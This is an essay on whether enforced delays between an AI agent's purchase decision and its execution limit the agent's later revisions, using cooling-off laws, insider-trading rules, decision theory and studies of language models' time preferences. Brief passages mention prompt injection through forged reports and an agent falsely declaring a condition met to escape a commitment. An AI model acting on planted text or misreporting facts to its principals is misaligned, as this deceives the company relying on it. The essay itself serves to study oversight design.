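# Whether enforced delays between an AI system's decision and its execution constrain its later revisions

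## What an enforced delay is and what it would have to prevent

An enforced delay is a minimum time, which an AI system cannot shorten, between the system's decision to take an action and the action taking effect. Legislators already impose similar waits on people, including shoppers, mortgage borrowers, and company insiders who want to sell their shares. While its action is delayed, an AI system can keep taking in information and can reconsider with very little effort. For example, it may decide on Monday to act on Wednesday, then learn something on Tuesday that makes it prefer not to act at all.

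The delay constrains the system's later revisions only if something other than the passing of time stops it from acting on that preference. Whether anything stops it depends on whether the system may cancel, what exactly it committed to, which of its other actions fall outside the delay, and who controls the queue in which the action waits.

### An order that waits from Monday to Wednesday

The systems in question are AI agents. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, reports gathering 211 meanings of the word and settles on a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is an outside function such as a web search or a payment. The model writes a request to use a tool, a surrounding program called the harness executes the request, and the result goes back into the model's input, where it can shape the next request.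 The loop ends at some stopping condition. An agent therefore sees new data after every call and can change course each time. Any such system has a small gap between request and execution, and an enforced delay stretches that gap from a moment to hours or days.

An agent that buys supplies for a small company decides on Monday to order a batch of goods and sends the order. The company's payment system holds every order for two days, so this one is executed on Wednesday. Monday is the decision time and Wednesday is the execution time. In between, the order is a pending action. On Tuesday the agent uses another tool to read a test report on the goods. A revision is whatever the agent does about the order because of the report. It might withdraw the order, halve the quantity, or leave the order alone and offset it with a different one.

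Agents of this sort are already on the market. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that many technology providers have launched purchase features and formed partnerships with established retailers. Busch's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026) cites estimates that agents could handle between 10 and 20 percent of e-commerce transactions by 2030, but that range is too wide to plan by and is better read as a sign of interest.

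The delay in the example is enforced because the payment system, not the agent, controls the hold. An agent can also choose to wait, but it can usually choose a shorter wait later, so its choice does not constrain it. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), which classifies software agents that analyse data alongside people, has four categories for the timing of an action: no delay, a delay of fixed length, a delay that the agent calculates from some measure, and a delay that lasts until another agent acknowledges the action. Because these categories sort delays by what ends them, a fixed two-day hold falls in the same category whether the agent can withdraw the action at any time or can no longer change it.

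A hold that the agent cannot shorten has to be external to the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent infrastructure" for external technical systems and shared protocols that shape how agents affect their surroundings without changing the agents themselves. It compares them to traffic lights, which make roads safer from outside the driver, whereas driver training changes the driver. The payment system's two-day hold is closer to a traffic light, and training an agent to be patient would be a form of driver training.

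### Three rules that share a name

"Cooling-off period" is a common name for at least three different rules, and they have quite different effects on revision.

One kind of delay comes before the decision. The EU's mortgage credit directive, in its chapter *Information and Practices Preliminary to the Conclusion of the Credit Agreement*, requires member states to give borrowers at least seven days to compare offers and assess their implications. A state may provide this time as a reflection period before the contract, a right of withdrawal after it, or a combination of the two. During a reflection period, the offer binds the lender, and the borrower may accept it at any time. Borrowers have to wait only if the state also bars them from accepting for up to the first 10 days. Even then, the wait is not an enforced delay in the sense used here, because the borrower has not yet decided anything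 and so has nothing to revise.

A cancellable delay comes after the decision and leaves the decider free to withdraw. For example, the notice in *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) states that a consumer may withdraw from a contract within 14 days without giving any reason, and that an unequivocal statement by letter, fax or e-mail is enough. Linklaters' *Digital commerce redefined* lists the application of cooling-off periods to purchases by software agents among the open questions. The difficulty probably arises because, as Busch points out, EU consumer law implicitly assumes that a human makes the purchasing decision.

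A binding delay also comes after the decision, but the decider can neither withdraw nor alter the action. Pure cases are harder to find in law. The nearest one here is Rule 10b5-1 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers company insiders a defence against charges of insider trading if they trade under a plan adopted before they had the inside information. In the text reproduced by govinfo (2018), one permitted form of plan leaves the insider no "subsequent influence" over how, when or whether to trade.

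Critics complained that insiders could start trading soon after adopting a plan, or adopt several overlapping plans and selectively cancel trades. In December 2022 the Commission announced amendments that added a wait, also called a cooling-off period. It lasts between 90 and 120 days for officers and directors, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Final Amendments to Rule 10b5-1 and Related Disclosure Requirements*. If an insider changes the amount, price or timing of the trades, the rule treats this as ending the old plan and adopting a new one, so the wait starts again. Cancelling one or more trades can also restart it.

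This is still not quite a binding delay, since the insider can drop a trade but cannot immediately replace it with a better-informed one. Even so, the insider's 90-day "cooling-off" period makes reconsideration harder, whereas the shopper's 14-day period lets the shopper reconsider freely.

### What Tuesday's news is worth

A numerical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. The goods cost 100 and will be worth 150 with probability 0.6 or 40 with probability 0.4, so buying them brings a gain of 50 or a loss of 60. The agent will learn which from Tuesday's report, but the seller's offer closes on Monday evening. Otherwise the agent could decide on Tuesday, and the delay would hardly matter.

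If the order is binding, the agent reads the report and can do nothing about it. The order's expected value on Monday is

0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 30 − 24 = 6.

If the agent may cancel free of charge, it keeps the order after a good report and withdraws it after a bad one, which brings in nothing and costs nothing:

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30.

The difference, 24, is the value of information: the gain in expected payoff from being able to choose after learning something instead of before. Here it equals the expected loss that the agent avoids, 0.4 × 60. More generally, for goods that cost *c* and have an uncertain worth *v*, and for a report that reveals *v* exactly, it is

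E[max(*v* − *c*, 0)] − max(E[*v* − *c*], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. The left-hand term describes an agent that sees the report and then buys only if buying pays. The right-hand term describes one that must settle on buying or not buying in advance. These formulas assume that the company cares only about average gains; a company that feared losses more than it valued equal gains would put a different figure on the report.

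The value of the right to cancel depends on how likely the news is to change what the agent does. If the goods were good with probability 0.9, the right would be worth only 0.1 × 60 = 6, because the agent would rarely use it. At a probability of 0.5, a binding order would lose 5 on average, so the agent would not place it, whereas a cancellable order would still be worth 25. A binding delay therefore affects Monday's decision as well as Tuesday's. It makes the agent turn down orders that it would have placed if it could cancel them, which in this example happens when the probability that the goods are good is below 6/11, or about 0.55.

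A report is worth less if it is unreliable. Return to the original odds and suppose that the report is right four times in five, whether the goods are good or bad. An agent that cancels after every bad report then loses some good orders and keeps some bad ones. The expected value of a cancellable order falls from 30 to 19.2, and the value of information falls from 24 to 13.2. Once the report's accuracy drops below 5/9, the agent does better to go ahead even after a bad report, so the right to cancel is worth nothing. A binding delay then prevents no revision, because a sensible agent would not have made one.

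A reflection period can match the cancellable delay if the offer stays open at the same price. Suppose the agent may not order before Wednesday and the price stays at 100. It reads the report on Tuesday, orders only if the goods are good, and again expects to gain 30. If the seller has read the same report and raised the price of good goods to 150, the agent gains nothing, which is worse than the expected gain of 6 from a binding order on Monday. The mortgage directive addresses this by making the offer binding on the lender throughout the reflection period.

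Whether the agent can revise its decision during the two days therefore depends on whether it can cancel the order. Extending both delays to two weeks would still leave the binding order worth 6 and the cancellable one worth 30. The length of the delay matters because it determines which news arrives before the order runs. If the report came out on Thursday, after the order had run, both orders would be worth 6, the same as an order that runs immediately on Monday. A cancellable delay thus gives an agent more room to revise than no delay, and a longer one tends to give it more. A company that introduced a two-day hold to make its agent stick to decisions, but let the agent cancel, would have given it more opportunity to change them.

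For an agent that works through tools, the two rules may differ only in that the harness accepts requests to withdraw a pending order under the cancellable rule. The right to cancel is also useless to an agent that is no longer running. If the loop reached its stopping condition on Monday after placing the order, the agent won't read Tuesday's report unless another process restarts it, and the cancellable order is worth 6 after all.

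### Two opposed reasons for wanting a delay

On these numbers, a binding delay looks like a mistake. An agent with stable aims can ignore news it has no use for, so being able to act on news cannot make it worse off as long as nobody else responds to its having that ability. Any reason to hold an agent to its decision must therefore come from outside this simple case.

One such reason is that a supplier may start production on Monday only if it can count on the order. Another is that the company may distrust what the agent will do with new information. Busch mentions prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text that the agent reads and treats as an instruction. If Tuesday's "report" is a forgery of this kind, it can't affect an order that the agent can no longer change. But a binding delay also blocks the response to a genuine report.

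Another reason for wanting a delay is almost the opposite, to allow revision. The agent may have made a mistake on Monday, and two days give it, or a person, time to notice and correct it. Revision is the only benefit here, so a delay that prevented it would just postpone the mistake.

Chan and colleagues separate the two aims in their catalogue of agent infrastructure. Commitment devices, which enforce commitments between agents, are in their view most important for avoiding cooperation problems. Oversight layers let someone such as the user intervene on an agent's actions, and rollbacks void or undo those actions. Both are most useful against misuse and misalignment, that is, against agents that people direct to bad ends or that pursue the wrong ends themselves. The two groups of tools may also be useful at different times. Oversight layers and rollbacks help with malfunctions immediately,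 even if few others adopt them, while commitment devices become most useful when agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. The catalogue has no separate entry for enforced delays, which could serve as either kind of tool depending on who may cancel the action.

The party that makes a decision need not be the one with the right to cancel it. The company could give that right to a manager and deny it to the agent, and the order would then bind the agent but not the company. How much value this recovers depends on how reliably the manager catches bad orders. If the manager cancels a bad order with probability *r* and never cancels a good one, the order is worth 6 + 24*r*. That is the full 30 if the manager catches every bad order, 18 if the manager catches half, and 6 if the manager catches none.

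This arrangement is probably closest to what people want from a delay that both restrains an AI system and protects its users. But a manager who hears about the test report only from the agent will tend to cancel when the agent recommends it, so the agent can strongly influence the manager's decision even though it can't revise the order itself.

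## When it pays to give up the power to revise: the theory of precommitment

In the purchase example, the right to cancel raised the value of an order from 6 to 30. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that has consistent preferences and learns and chooses in the standard way. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

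Precommitment means restricting one's own later options in advance. If Good's assumptions hold, it is at best harmless, and an agent has no reason to accept a binding delay when it could have a cancellable one without giving anything up. Precommitment can help only if an assumption fails, which may happen because the agent's preferences change, someone manipulates the information, or others respond to the agent's ability to revise.

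### Why free information does not hurt a consistent agent

Suppose an agent has to pick one act from a fixed list. It can pick now, or it can first learn the answer to some question. Write P(*e*) for the probability of each possible answer *e*, and V(*a*, *e*) for the expected payoff of act *a* if the answer is *e*. The short proof in Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* compares two quantities, in which the sums run over all the answers:

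choosing now: max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) V(*a*, *e*)

choosing after the answer: Σ P(*e*) [max over *a* of V(*a*, *e*)]

An agent that waits for the answer can choose the best act for each possible answer, while an agent that chooses now must use the same act for all of them. For each answer, the best act does at least as well as the one the agent would have fixed beforehand, so waiting does at least as well overall. The two do equally well if a single act is best whatever the answer.

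In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare a binding order to a single tax regime imposed on every state by a government that wants to maximise the country's total net income. If the government instead gave each state the regime that suits it best, every state would do at least as well, and so would the country.

The theorem concerns averages, so a report may still mislead the agent on a particular day. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's argument to agents that revise their beliefs on uncertain information.

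The proof does require that learning cost nothing. The agent must also update by conditionalisation, meaning that after learning *e*, its probability for a claim *h* becomes its earlier probability for *h* and *e* together, divided by its earlier probability for *e*. It must then choose the act with the highest expected payoff, using the same payoffs as before. Finally, learning must not change the acts' payoffs or how likely the relevant events are. In Schwarz's example, this last condition fails because reading a crime novel's plot summary before deciding whether to read the novel spoils the book.

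A less obvious requirement is that the agent can tell which answer it has received. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand and 60 possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position on either side. Bets on odd and even positions each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if correct. Someone who does not look values both bets at 50 cents and buys neither. If the hand is at 53, someone who looks can narrow its position only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. At an even position, the observer bets on odd and also loses, so looking always costs 60 cents. One can object that a glance makes the middle position by far the most likely, in which case looking would help. The case probably matters little for an agent that receives information as text, since it can reread exactly what it received.

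Manipulated information is a more practical worry. Ahmed and Salow cite work by Geanakoplos (1989) that traces failures of the theorem to agents that, among other faults, take a signal at face value. Suppose a rival wants the goods in the purchase example and sends the agent a forged bad report for a fraction *f* of the good consignments. An agent that trusts every report expects 30(1 − *f*) from a cancellable order. Once *f* exceeds 0.8, this is less than the 6 that a binding order is worth. An agent that knows *f* would ignore bad reports beyond that point and never expect less than 6. In this example, then, the binding delay helps only an agent that can't account for forgeries, and only if forgeries are very common. The danger is greater when a forgery can prompt the agent to do something worse than cancel.

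Other parties can also respond to the agent's ability to revise. A supplier, for example, may start production only for a firm order. In an example from Schwarz, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes according to whether she expected the agent to look out of the window to check for rain. If she expected it to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If not, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it does not look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it does look, it becomes confident that she foresaw this and takes the black box, which by its earlier estimate is worth only 50 cents. This reasoning assumes causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. In both examples the information is free, but others act differently when they expect the agent to use it.

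### Preferences that change with the date

Good's proof also assumes that the agent will still want on Wednesday what it wanted on Monday. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked what happens otherwise. He imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period. No news arrives, and the person may reconsider at any time. Seen from date τ, a plan *C* has the value

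Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(*t* − τ) *u*[*C*(*t*), *t*] d*t*.

Here *u* is the satisfaction that consumption brings at time *t*, and λ is the weight that satisfaction receives because of its distance from the present. Strotz distinguished this distance from the calendar date. He might care about champagne on 26 September because that day is his birthday, and that reason carries the same weight all year. But if he cares less about the champagne because it is far off, its weight may rise as the day approaches.

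The person will keep to the original plan without outside help only if λ(*t*) = *k*^*t* for some constant *k*, which means discounting all future dates at a constant rate. Under this rule, the weight of one date relative to another depends only on the gap between them, so someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will make the same division in 1957. This holds however steeply the person discounts, so even a very impatient person will keep to the plan if the rate is constant.

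Any other pattern of discounting can produce time inconsistency, where an agent prefers one plan now and a different one when the time comes to carry it out, even though it has learned nothing new. The best-known pattern is present bias. In its simplest form, an agent gives today's rewards their full value and multiplies all later rewards by 0.5, however far off they are. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 10 on day 2 and a reward of 15 on day 3. On day 0 it values these at 5 and 7.5, so it chooses to wait for the 15. On day 2 the 10 is immediate and counts in full, while the 15 still counts as 7.5, so the agent now prefers the 10.

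A binding delay set on day 0 preserves the patient choice, but a cancellable one does not if the agent can drop the 15 on day 2 and take the 10 immediately. *Present bias examples* describes the same reversal with $100 and $110 a week apart, where asking the person to reconsider is enough to cause it. On day 0, the agent would prefer a binding commitment to any amount above 10 on day 3 over a freedom it expects to misuse, so it would give up almost 5 of the 15 to be bound.

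The length of the delay matters less than its timing. A hold that began on day 1 would work as well as one that began on day 0, because both rewards are still in the future on day 1. The agent can also keep the right to cancel if the hold applies to the alternative too. If a request for the 10 has to wait a day, an agent that asks for it on day 2 would receive it on day 3, when it could have had 15, so it has no reason to ask. The cancellable delay fails in the original example because it doesn't apply to the 10.

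### Binding oneself, or planning around the conflict

Strotz described two strategies for people who foresee such a conflict. One is precommitment, which means making the later action irrevocable or arranging a penalty for departing from the plan. For example, he took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money earlier. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually carry out. The agent in the earlier example would plan from the start to take the 10 on day 2, because it knows it will not wait for the 15.

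Strotz thought that people who foresee the conflict always prefer to precommit if the future is certain. He thought precommitment is rare because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so are willing to give something up to keep the freedom to choose later. In the example, suppose the 15 becomes unavailable with probability *q*, and the agent finds out whether it has on day 2, before it chooses. If the agent has bound itself to the 15, its expected value on day 0 is 7.5(1 − *q*). If it is free, it takes the 10 in either case, which is worth 5 on day 0. Binding is therefore better only if *q* is below one third.

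The agent could do better still by binding itself to a conditional plan, which states in advance which action follows which observation. The plan here would be to wait for the 15 unless it has fallen through. At *q* = 0.2 this is worth 7, compared with 6 for the unconditional commitment and 5 for staying free to revise. But something other than the agent's own preference has to establish whether the 15 has fallen through. Otherwise, the agent could falsely declare on day 2 that it had.

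Strotz also gave a reason to put distance between a decision and its effects. He trusted people to decide well about saving if the decision covered only the period starting a couple of years ahead. He also noted that the US Army offered volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, which attracted people who wanted the army's security but did not want it yet. A binding delay similarly lets people or agents settle a matter before temptation is close, which a commitment that takes effect at once does not.

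Whether the earlier preference should prevail is a separate question. Strotz doubted that it had a general answer, since a person over time is like a series of different people, each with a claim to decide. The question is easier for an agent that buys goods on a company's behalf, because the company can ask which of the agent's preferences matches its own and bind the agent only if the earlier one does.

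### What deleting options can repair

Economists divide agents with present bias into naive ones, which expect their later choices to be free of it, and sophisticated ones, which predict it correctly. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) compares the two on any task that can be drawn as a graph, where nodes are situations and edges are steps with known costs. An agent travels from a start to a target and tries to keep its total cost low, but at each node it counts the next step at *b* times its real cost, where *b* is greater than 1. Setting *b* = 2 doubles the weight on present costs, which is the same bias as halving the weight on future costs with the 0.5 above.

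With *b* = 2, an agent counts immediate effort double. A report might take 1 unit of effort to write on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday the naive agent compares 2 for writing it now with 1.5 for writing it on Friday, so it waits. On Friday it compares 3 for writing it now with 2.25 for Saturday, so it waits again and ends up spending 2.25. The sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that it would wait on Friday, so it compares writing now with writing on Saturday. Since 2 is less than 2.25, it writes the report on Thursday and spends 1.

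Foresight does not always help. If Friday is the last possible day, both agents put the report off until it takes 1.5 units of effort, because the sophisticated agent still gives its present effort too much weight. Removing the option to wait would fix this, as would making the agent choose its working day on Wednesday and holding it to the choice. On Wednesday the effort would lie in the future whichever day it chose, so it would compare 1 with 1.5 and choose the smaller.

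Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent with bias *b* never incurs more than *b* times the lowest possible cost, however large the graph. A naive agent's cost can exceed the lowest one by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the graph. If an agent knows it is biased but overestimates the bias as *b*′, its cost is at most *b*′ times the minimum. If it underestimates the bias even slightly, it can do as badly as a naive agent in the worst case. Overestimating the bias is therefore safer than underestimating it when building safeguards into a plan.

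The results reverse when the agent collects rewards along the way instead of incurring costs. A naive agent always gets at least 1/*b* of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one may get only an exponentially small fraction of it. In some graphs, a sophisticated agent will set out for a certain reward at the target but not for a larger one. The larger reward would make it willing to take a route later that it would otherwise have abandoned, and at the outset it considers that route too costly.

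A commitment device in this model is a change to the graph at the outset, such as deleting edges. In any reward-collecting graph, deleting at most a fraction ε of the edges can guarantee the sophisticated agent a share of about *n*^(−ε/2) of the best total, where *n* measures the size of the graph. With *n* = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, this share is about half, ignoring a constant factor that the formula leaves unspecified. That is much better than an exponentially small share, but the guaranteed share still shrinks as the graph grows, and somebody has to know which edges to delete.

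In this model, a binding delay deletes the edges that lead away from a pending action, while a cancellable delay leaves them in place. But the graph contains no chance events, and the agent knows every cost from the start, so new information can never make a deleted edge the better choice. The model shows how much a commitment device can help against present bias, but it leaves out the uncertainty that Strotz thought made precommitment rare.

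### Keeping to a plan without being held to it

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that an agent can do without such devices. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted that plan, even if it would otherwise choose differently when the time comes. In the present-bias example, it chooses the 15 on day 0 and waits on day 2, although nothing prevents it from taking the 10.

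If binding uses up 2 of the 15, a sophisticated agent that binds itself gets 13 on day 3, while a resolute agent, which needs no commitment device, gets the full 15 on the same day. The resolute agent's result is better judged from any date, including day 2. It can also still cancel if circumstances really change. For such an agent, a cancellable delay does everything a binding one does, provided the agent can tell new information from temptation.

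The objection is that on day 2 the agent has no reason to wait. Strotz called it irrational to obey a plan just because it looked best at an earlier date. Having once chosen the 15 doesn't make it worth more to the agent now. If adopting the plan makes the agent prefer the 15 on day 2 as well, the conflict is gone and the agent doesn't need to be resolute. McClennen would reply that judging each choice in isolation is why the sophisticated agent ends up 2 short.

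Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) makes the objection harder to avoid. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning if the person had the intention at midnight, whether or not they later drink. Kavka rules out outside help, such as a contract that penalises not drinking. By the afternoon the payment has already been decided, so drinking would bring only illness.

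In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person receives a million dollars for intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next day that would make them ill for a day, whether or not they then drink it. The night between intention and act works like a cancellable delay, but the problem arises before anyone cancels. People who expect to have no reason to drink tomorrow will expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how they can sincerely intend to do what they expect not to do. Kavka concluded that reasons for having an intention are not enough to produce it if there is no reason for the act itself. A binding delay, which he excludes, would solve the problem, because someone who could hand the decision to a machine at midnight would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars.

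David Gauthier defended drinking the toxin, arguing that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so still leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. The drinker ends up ill but has a million dollars, while a person who could not form the intention to drink stays well but gets no money. The objection is that by the afternoon the person can do better than either by not drinking, since they would then stay well and keep the money.

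Michael Bratman distinguished the toxin case from ordinary temptation by asking how the agent will later view the choice. Someone who gives in and takes the 10 on day 2 will probably wish on day 3 that they had waited, but someone who leaves the toxin alone will not regret it. This seems the more useful test for deciding when to hold an agent to a plan. It supports holding the present-biased agent to its choice, but not executing an action whose only remaining justification is that somebody once decided on it.

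### Do language models change their minds without news?

Strotz's argument applies to an AI agent only if its preferences shift as the date of an action approaches. Text in a language model's input, such as the current date, indicates how close the action is, so any present bias would show up as a change in the model's response when that text changes. Researchers have begun to measure how models weigh sooner rewards against later ones, with mixed results.

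Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and more money later. The answers yield a discount rate *k*, under the usual assumption that a reward *A* delayed by *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*). People in the comparison group had a *k* of about 0.013, so a delay of 77 days halves a reward's value. The same loss takes 400 days for Qwen3-4B, a small open model (*k* = 0.0025), and 625 days for the Claude and Gemini models tested (*k* = 0.0016).

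These models look patient, but they may still be inconsistent over time. The formula departs from Strotz's constant rate, so an agent that followed it exactly would be liable to reverse its choices however small its *k*. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that whether models follow the formula is an open question. The questionnaire also can't separate a special weight on the present from ordinary discounting, because one of the rewards is always available today. To test for time inconsistency, an experimenter would also need to offer a choice between two later dates, such as 10 on day 2 or 15 on day 3, and then repeat it with the prompt moved forward to day 2.

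The apparent patience was also fragile. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a binary search to find the size of later reward at which the model's choice changed, testing amounts up to 20 times the immediate reward. When Qwen3-4B answered directly, they found a switching point for 26 of the 27 questions. When it reasoned in writing first, they found one for only 10. In one of the other 17, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern, with more switching points when it reasoned in writing first. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that the effects of the premium's size and the wait's length on the choice differ greatly between model families, with weak or irregular trends in Qwen3-4B and in a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B.

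Larger models did better on a related test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, for an investor with a deadline of between one and five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly in at least 95 percent of cases, though the smaller Claude models relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. We should not assume that the agents companies now deploy share the small models' failures.

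The wording of a prompt can also change a model's time preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under future-oriented and present-oriented prompts, and found that models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future. An agent's input keeps growing while its action waits, so text containing no information about the goods might still change how the agent weighs them. This would be a change of preference in Strotz's sense, but with a different cause.

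Studies of risk suggest further ways for a decision to change without new information. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between assets with different returns and risks. The models ranked the assets consistently, but moving an option within the menu or adding a plainly inferior one could change how strongly they preferred one asset to another. This changes the choice itself only when the options are nearly equal in value. A post titled *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that, across 25,920 calls, four recent models often chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. If a company has its agent choose an order on Monday and asks it on Tuesday what the order is worth, the valuation may conflict with the choice even though nothing has happened in between.

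Buchanan and Foster also found that attitudes to risk differ between the major laboratories' models. If a company replaces the model behind its agent while an order is pending, an agent with different preferences may therefore review that order. This resembles Strotz's picture of a person as a series of different people. But the company may well have replaced the model because it trusts the new one more, in which case it has no reason to protect the old decision.

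Chance may be a stronger reason to limit revision than present bias. A language model usually draws its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on an internal score for each option and on a setting called temperature. If two options' scores differ by *g* and the temperature is τ, the formula in Buchanan and Foster gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*g*/τ)), which is about 95 percent when *g* = 3 and τ = 1. Suppose that, with the same *g* and τ, the harness asks the agent every hour for two days whether to keep a good order, each answer is an independent draw, and a single "cancel" is final. The probability that the agent keeps the order through all 48 reviews is only about 10 percent.

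In the purchase example, a cancellable order under hourly review would be worth at most 0.6 × 0.1 × 50 = 3, half the value of a binding order. Good's theorem fails here because the agent does not reliably choose the act it rates highest. The calculation probably overstates the loss, since an agent that sees its earlier answers may tend to repeat them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a repetition effect in its model of choice, along with a discount factor that is constant from step to step. The model therefore has no term for present bias, and a reversal near the date would have to be attributed to something else.

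A waiting task would more closely resemble a pending action. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the experiments in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait for a larger reward, and analyses waiting minute by minute. To detect present bias, such a test would have to distinguish a model that takes the smaller reward because it is immediate from one that takes it because it has had many chances to.

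If chance is the main problem, the company does not need a binding delay. It can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature or asking less often. If there is only one review, after Tuesday's report, and that review goes wrong one time in twenty whether the goods are good or bad, the cancellable order is worth 27.3. That is close to the full 30 and far above the 6 of a binding order.

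## Cooling-off rules: delays that keep the right to cancel

A company that lets its AI agent cancel a pending order gives it much the same right that legislators give to shoppers. Britain adopted an early cooling-off rule in its Hire Purchase Act of 1964, Michigan followed in 1965, and other US states soon did the same. Legislators expected these rules to work mainly by giving buyers time to calm down, think again and withdraw from a bad bargain once the salesman had left. A language model has no need to calm down, so it matters whether the waits work by calming people or in some other way that could also apply to an AI system.

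### From the signature to the deadline

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has had a Cooling-Off Rule in force since 1974. It applies when a seller solicits a sale in person and the buyer agrees to it away from the seller's place of business, for example at home. *§ 429.1 The Rule*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires the seller to hand over a completed receipt or a copy of the contract.

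The FTC's *The Cooling-Off Rule*, a leaflet for shoppers, explains that the buyer may cancel for a full refund until midnight of the third business day after the sale. A seller who receives a valid cancellation notice then has ten business days to refund all payments, return any traded-in property and release any claim on the buyer's property that secured the debt, according to the Federal Register (1995). The rule gives the seller no matching right to cancel, and the sale stands if the buyer does nothing.

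The EU right of withdrawal has a similar structure, but its period starts at a different point. *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* gives consumers 14 days to withdraw, counted from the day they receive the goods or, for services, from the conclusion of the contract. The consumer may have to pay for return postage and for any loss of value caused by handling the goods more than an inspection requires. Again, only the buyer may withdraw, and the purchase stands if the buyer does nothing.

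An EU buyer can cancel an order while waiting for the goods and for two weeks after they arrive. The right therefore continues after the order is executed, and the buyer can use it after seeing the goods. The directive makes an exception where the price depends on financial market movements that the trader can't control. Without this exception, a consumer could order gold coins, watch the gold price for two weeks and return them only if it fell.

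Legislators have not always distinguished a right to cancel from a wait before the decision. In 1968 the US House of Representatives adopted a clause that would have required lenders to disclose the terms of certain loans secured on a home three days before the contract. The conference that reconciled the House and Senate bills replaced this with a right to cancel within three business days after the contract. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, found no stated reason for the change. Both versions give the borrower three days, but a borrower who does nothing in that time has a loan only under the right to cancel.

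### How often buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 US businesses, most of them home improvement contractors, to ask how many customers used their right to cancel. Only 200 agreed to answer, and 155 of those gave customers written notice of the right. Of the 155, 35 percent said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said that fewer than 1 percent did. Three percent said that at least a tenth of their buyers cancelled. By comparison, the agent in the purchase example cancels 40 percent of its orders, because the report is bad 40 percent of the time.

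These are the sellers' own estimates, and nine in ten of the businesses declined to take part. Sovern suspects that those who answered were more conscientious than the rest, so their customers would have had less to regret. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), he added that sellers may have responded to the rules by offering better deals. The right to cancel could therefore do some good even if nobody uses it, although his article argues that cancellations are probably too rare to deter bad sellers.

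One likely reason for the low numbers is that buyers learned little during the three days. A 1981 survey for the FTC, which Sovern also describes, questioned more than 1,400 consumers. None of those who had bought something covered by the rule had used it to cancel, but about 82 percent of the buyers had received their goods only after the three days were over. Until then they had only the contract and their memory of the sales talk to judge by, much like an agent whose test report comes out after the delay ends. The EU cancellation period avoids this problem because it starts on delivery.

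Another possible reason is that people value a thing more once they think of it as theirs. Sovern cites an experiment in which some people received a mug and others a candy bar, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap for the other item. He suggests that signing a contract may create a similar attachment before the goods arrive.

Spoken reminders seem to make buyers more likely to use their right to cancel. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53 percent said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. The sellers chose whether to mention it, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, but a spoken reminder can inform buyers who never read the notice.

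Requiring customers to confirm a purchase, instead of treating their silence as consent, might help more. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* summarises research at Deakin University, which found that customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Under a model law that the US National Consumer Law Center drafted in 1970, a consumer who agreed to a purchase away from the seller's premises would have owed nothing until they confirmed it in writing.

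The door-to-door rule puts the wait after the decision and relies on the buyer to calm down and then take the trouble to cancel. The surveys suggest that few buyers do both.

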